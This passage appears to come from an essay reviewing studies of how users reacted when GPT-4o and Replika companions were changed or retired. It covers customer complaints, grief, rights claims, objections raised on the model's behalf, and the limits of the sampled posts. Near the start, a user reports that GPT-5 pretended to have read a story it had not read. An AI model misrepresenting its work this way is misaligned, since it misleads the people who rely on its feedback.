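Many complaints were about work or quality. One user told OpenAI that losing GPT-4o without warning was "a huge blow to business". *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new AI models, paraphrases a writer who had relied on GPT-4o to critique fiction. The writer complained that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story it clearly hadn't.

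Other users said OpenAI had violated a right. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and called this a basic right. Lai tested whether such language was more common when people felt that OpenAI had forced the change on them. Of the 31 posts that used strongly coercive terms such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also mentioned users' rights or their say in decisions, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Language about friendship or grief showed no similar pattern. Lai calls the result suggestive because so few posts used strongly coercive terms.

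The autonomy in question here is the user's, whereas the 2016 ownership experiments concerned the autonomy of the being that someone might own. In *Ethical Tensions in Human-AI Companionship*, Ciriello, Hannon and colleagues likewise identify a conflict between autonomy and control in the Replika case, and Lai's summary specifies that it is between users and the provider.

### The user who lost someone

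Another user in Lai's study wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Rui was the user's ChatGPT companion, and the user thought Rui couldn't exist on a different model. A refund wouldn't address this objection, and a more capable model might not either.

De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 people who used AI companions to imagine an update that either made their companion cold and uninterested in them or changed nothing. Some also read that they could return to the original version. Participants then rated how much they would mourn, on a scale up to 100.

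| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion becomes cold | 51 | 39 |
| Nothing changes | 8 | 16 |

People expected to mourn less when they could return to the old model, but they still expected to mourn a good deal. When nothing had changed, offering a way back made things slightly worse, perhaps because it led people to suspect a hidden change. Restoring an old model may therefore not fully satisfy users who felt they had lost it.

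Users can also experience an improvement as a loss. In another experiment, with 302 users, an update let the companion talk to more than 8,000 people at once and be in love with over 600 of them. Participants agreed that this version was technically more capable, but their average mourning score was 40, compared with 21 when the update only improved the companion's command of language and 14 when nothing changed.

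Users described the loss of their AI companions in personal terms. De Freitas and colleagues read 100 of the Reddit posts that their software had classified as sad. In 60 of them, the writer was sad about changes to their Replika, and in 40 the writer felt they had lost it. Forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. The Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* reports that some users called their companions "lobotomized".

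The commentary *Replika your money or your wife* (giovanh, 2023) compared the change to "having your pet lobotomised, remotely, by some corporate owner". In this comparison, the companion has two owners, the user and the company. Some users may see it similarly, accepting that Luka owns the software but feeling that the character is theirs because they named it, designed its appearance and talked to it for years. However, "my Replika" may express a relationship rather than ownership, as "my dentist" does.

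Grief is weak evidence of what people think about ownership. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn various losses. The average rating was 75 for a pet, 64 for their Replika and 47 for a favourite brand. Nearly all of these users had owned pets, so they could evidently own something and still grieve for it.

The same person can object both as a customer and as a friend. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments, includes one from a Japanese user who had cried all morning over a lost bond, then asked OpenAI to let people choose the earlier model again. Wu found that among posts giving a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited attachment and trust, the most common reasons, and 29% cited users' rights and fair treatment.

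### Objections for the model's own sake

Clear examples of people objecting on the AI's behalf are harder to find. The plea that gave Lai's study its title, "Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human", is based on how the model feels to the person using it, although the word "kill" makes it sound like an objection on the model's behalf. Another user at least thought it was possible to be unfair to a model, and asked fellow protesters not to hate GPT-5 because "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy."

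After getting Lily Rose back, Butterworth worried that she would become "an obsolete model, forgotten by the developers", and said that "ultimately it's about her". His concern seems to have been partly for her, since he already had what he wanted as a customer, although he also stood to lose her again.

People who wanted a model retired sometimes spoke of it dying, just as mourners did when they argued for keeping it. An OpenAI employee known as Roon wrote, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." By "insufficiently aligned" he presumably meant that it didn't behave as safely or as well as its developers intended.

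Neither study of #keep4o shows how many people objected for the model's sake. Lai's ten categories were all about users' dependence on the model, so a post about the model's interests had no category of its own. Wu's category for rights and welfare applied to 3,371 posts, about 6% of those Wu could classify. It combined claims about AI with claims about people, so the number of posts specifically about AI could be far smaller.

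We can distinguish the three objections more clearly by asking what would answer each of them.

| What the company does | For the customer | For the user who lost a companion | For the model's sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds the subscription | Answers most of the objection | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| Restores access for existing users | Answers the objection | Answers much of it | Helps if being in use is good for the model |
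| Stores the weights without public access | Doesn't help | Leaves hope of a return | Answers an objection to erasing it |

Luka and OpenAI both restored access, and OpenAI's stated reasons were about its users. Anthropic's promise to store model weights does little for a customer who wants to talk to a retired model now. It makes more sense as a precaution in case models have interests of their own, or as a way to keep later restoration possible. Anthropic's decision to keep Opus 3 available to subscribers helps customers more directly.

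People can also object on a model's behalf while accepting that a company owns it, as they can with a pet and its owner. Someone could say that Anthropic owns Opus 3 and that erasing it would still wrong it. Denying the company's ownership would require a further claim, such as that the model belongs to itself. None of the users quoted here said that.

### Who was posting

People who post about a chatbot are not typical of the public, or even of chatbot users. Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of them. Wu's much larger collection came from 6,270 accounts, but it included only posts with the hashtag #keep4o, which people who were glad to see GPT-4o retired had little reason to use.

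The Replika evidence also comes mainly from enthusiasts. De Freitas and colleagues recruited 101 users from Reddit forums about the app and found that they felt closer to their AI companions than to a close human friend. People who deleted Replika after a week would presumably have answered differently.

OpenAI's figure of 0.1% suggests that few people still depended on GPT-4o by January 2026, but it probably understates interest in the model. After August 2025, only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so if OpenAI counted everyone who used ChatGPT, many of them didn't have that option. The figure also doesn't show whether people who had switched to newer models thought OpenAI should keep the old one for others.

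None of these studies polled the general public, so we can't use them to estimate how many people think that OpenAI or Luka acted wrongly. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues included people other than the protesters, but all the participants used AI companions, and the questions were about loss and the value of the product. A poll could describe a company retiring a popular chatbot and ask separately whether the company owes its customers a refund, whether it should keep the chatbot running for people who are attached to it, whether switching the chatbot off wrongs it, and who owns the chatbot.
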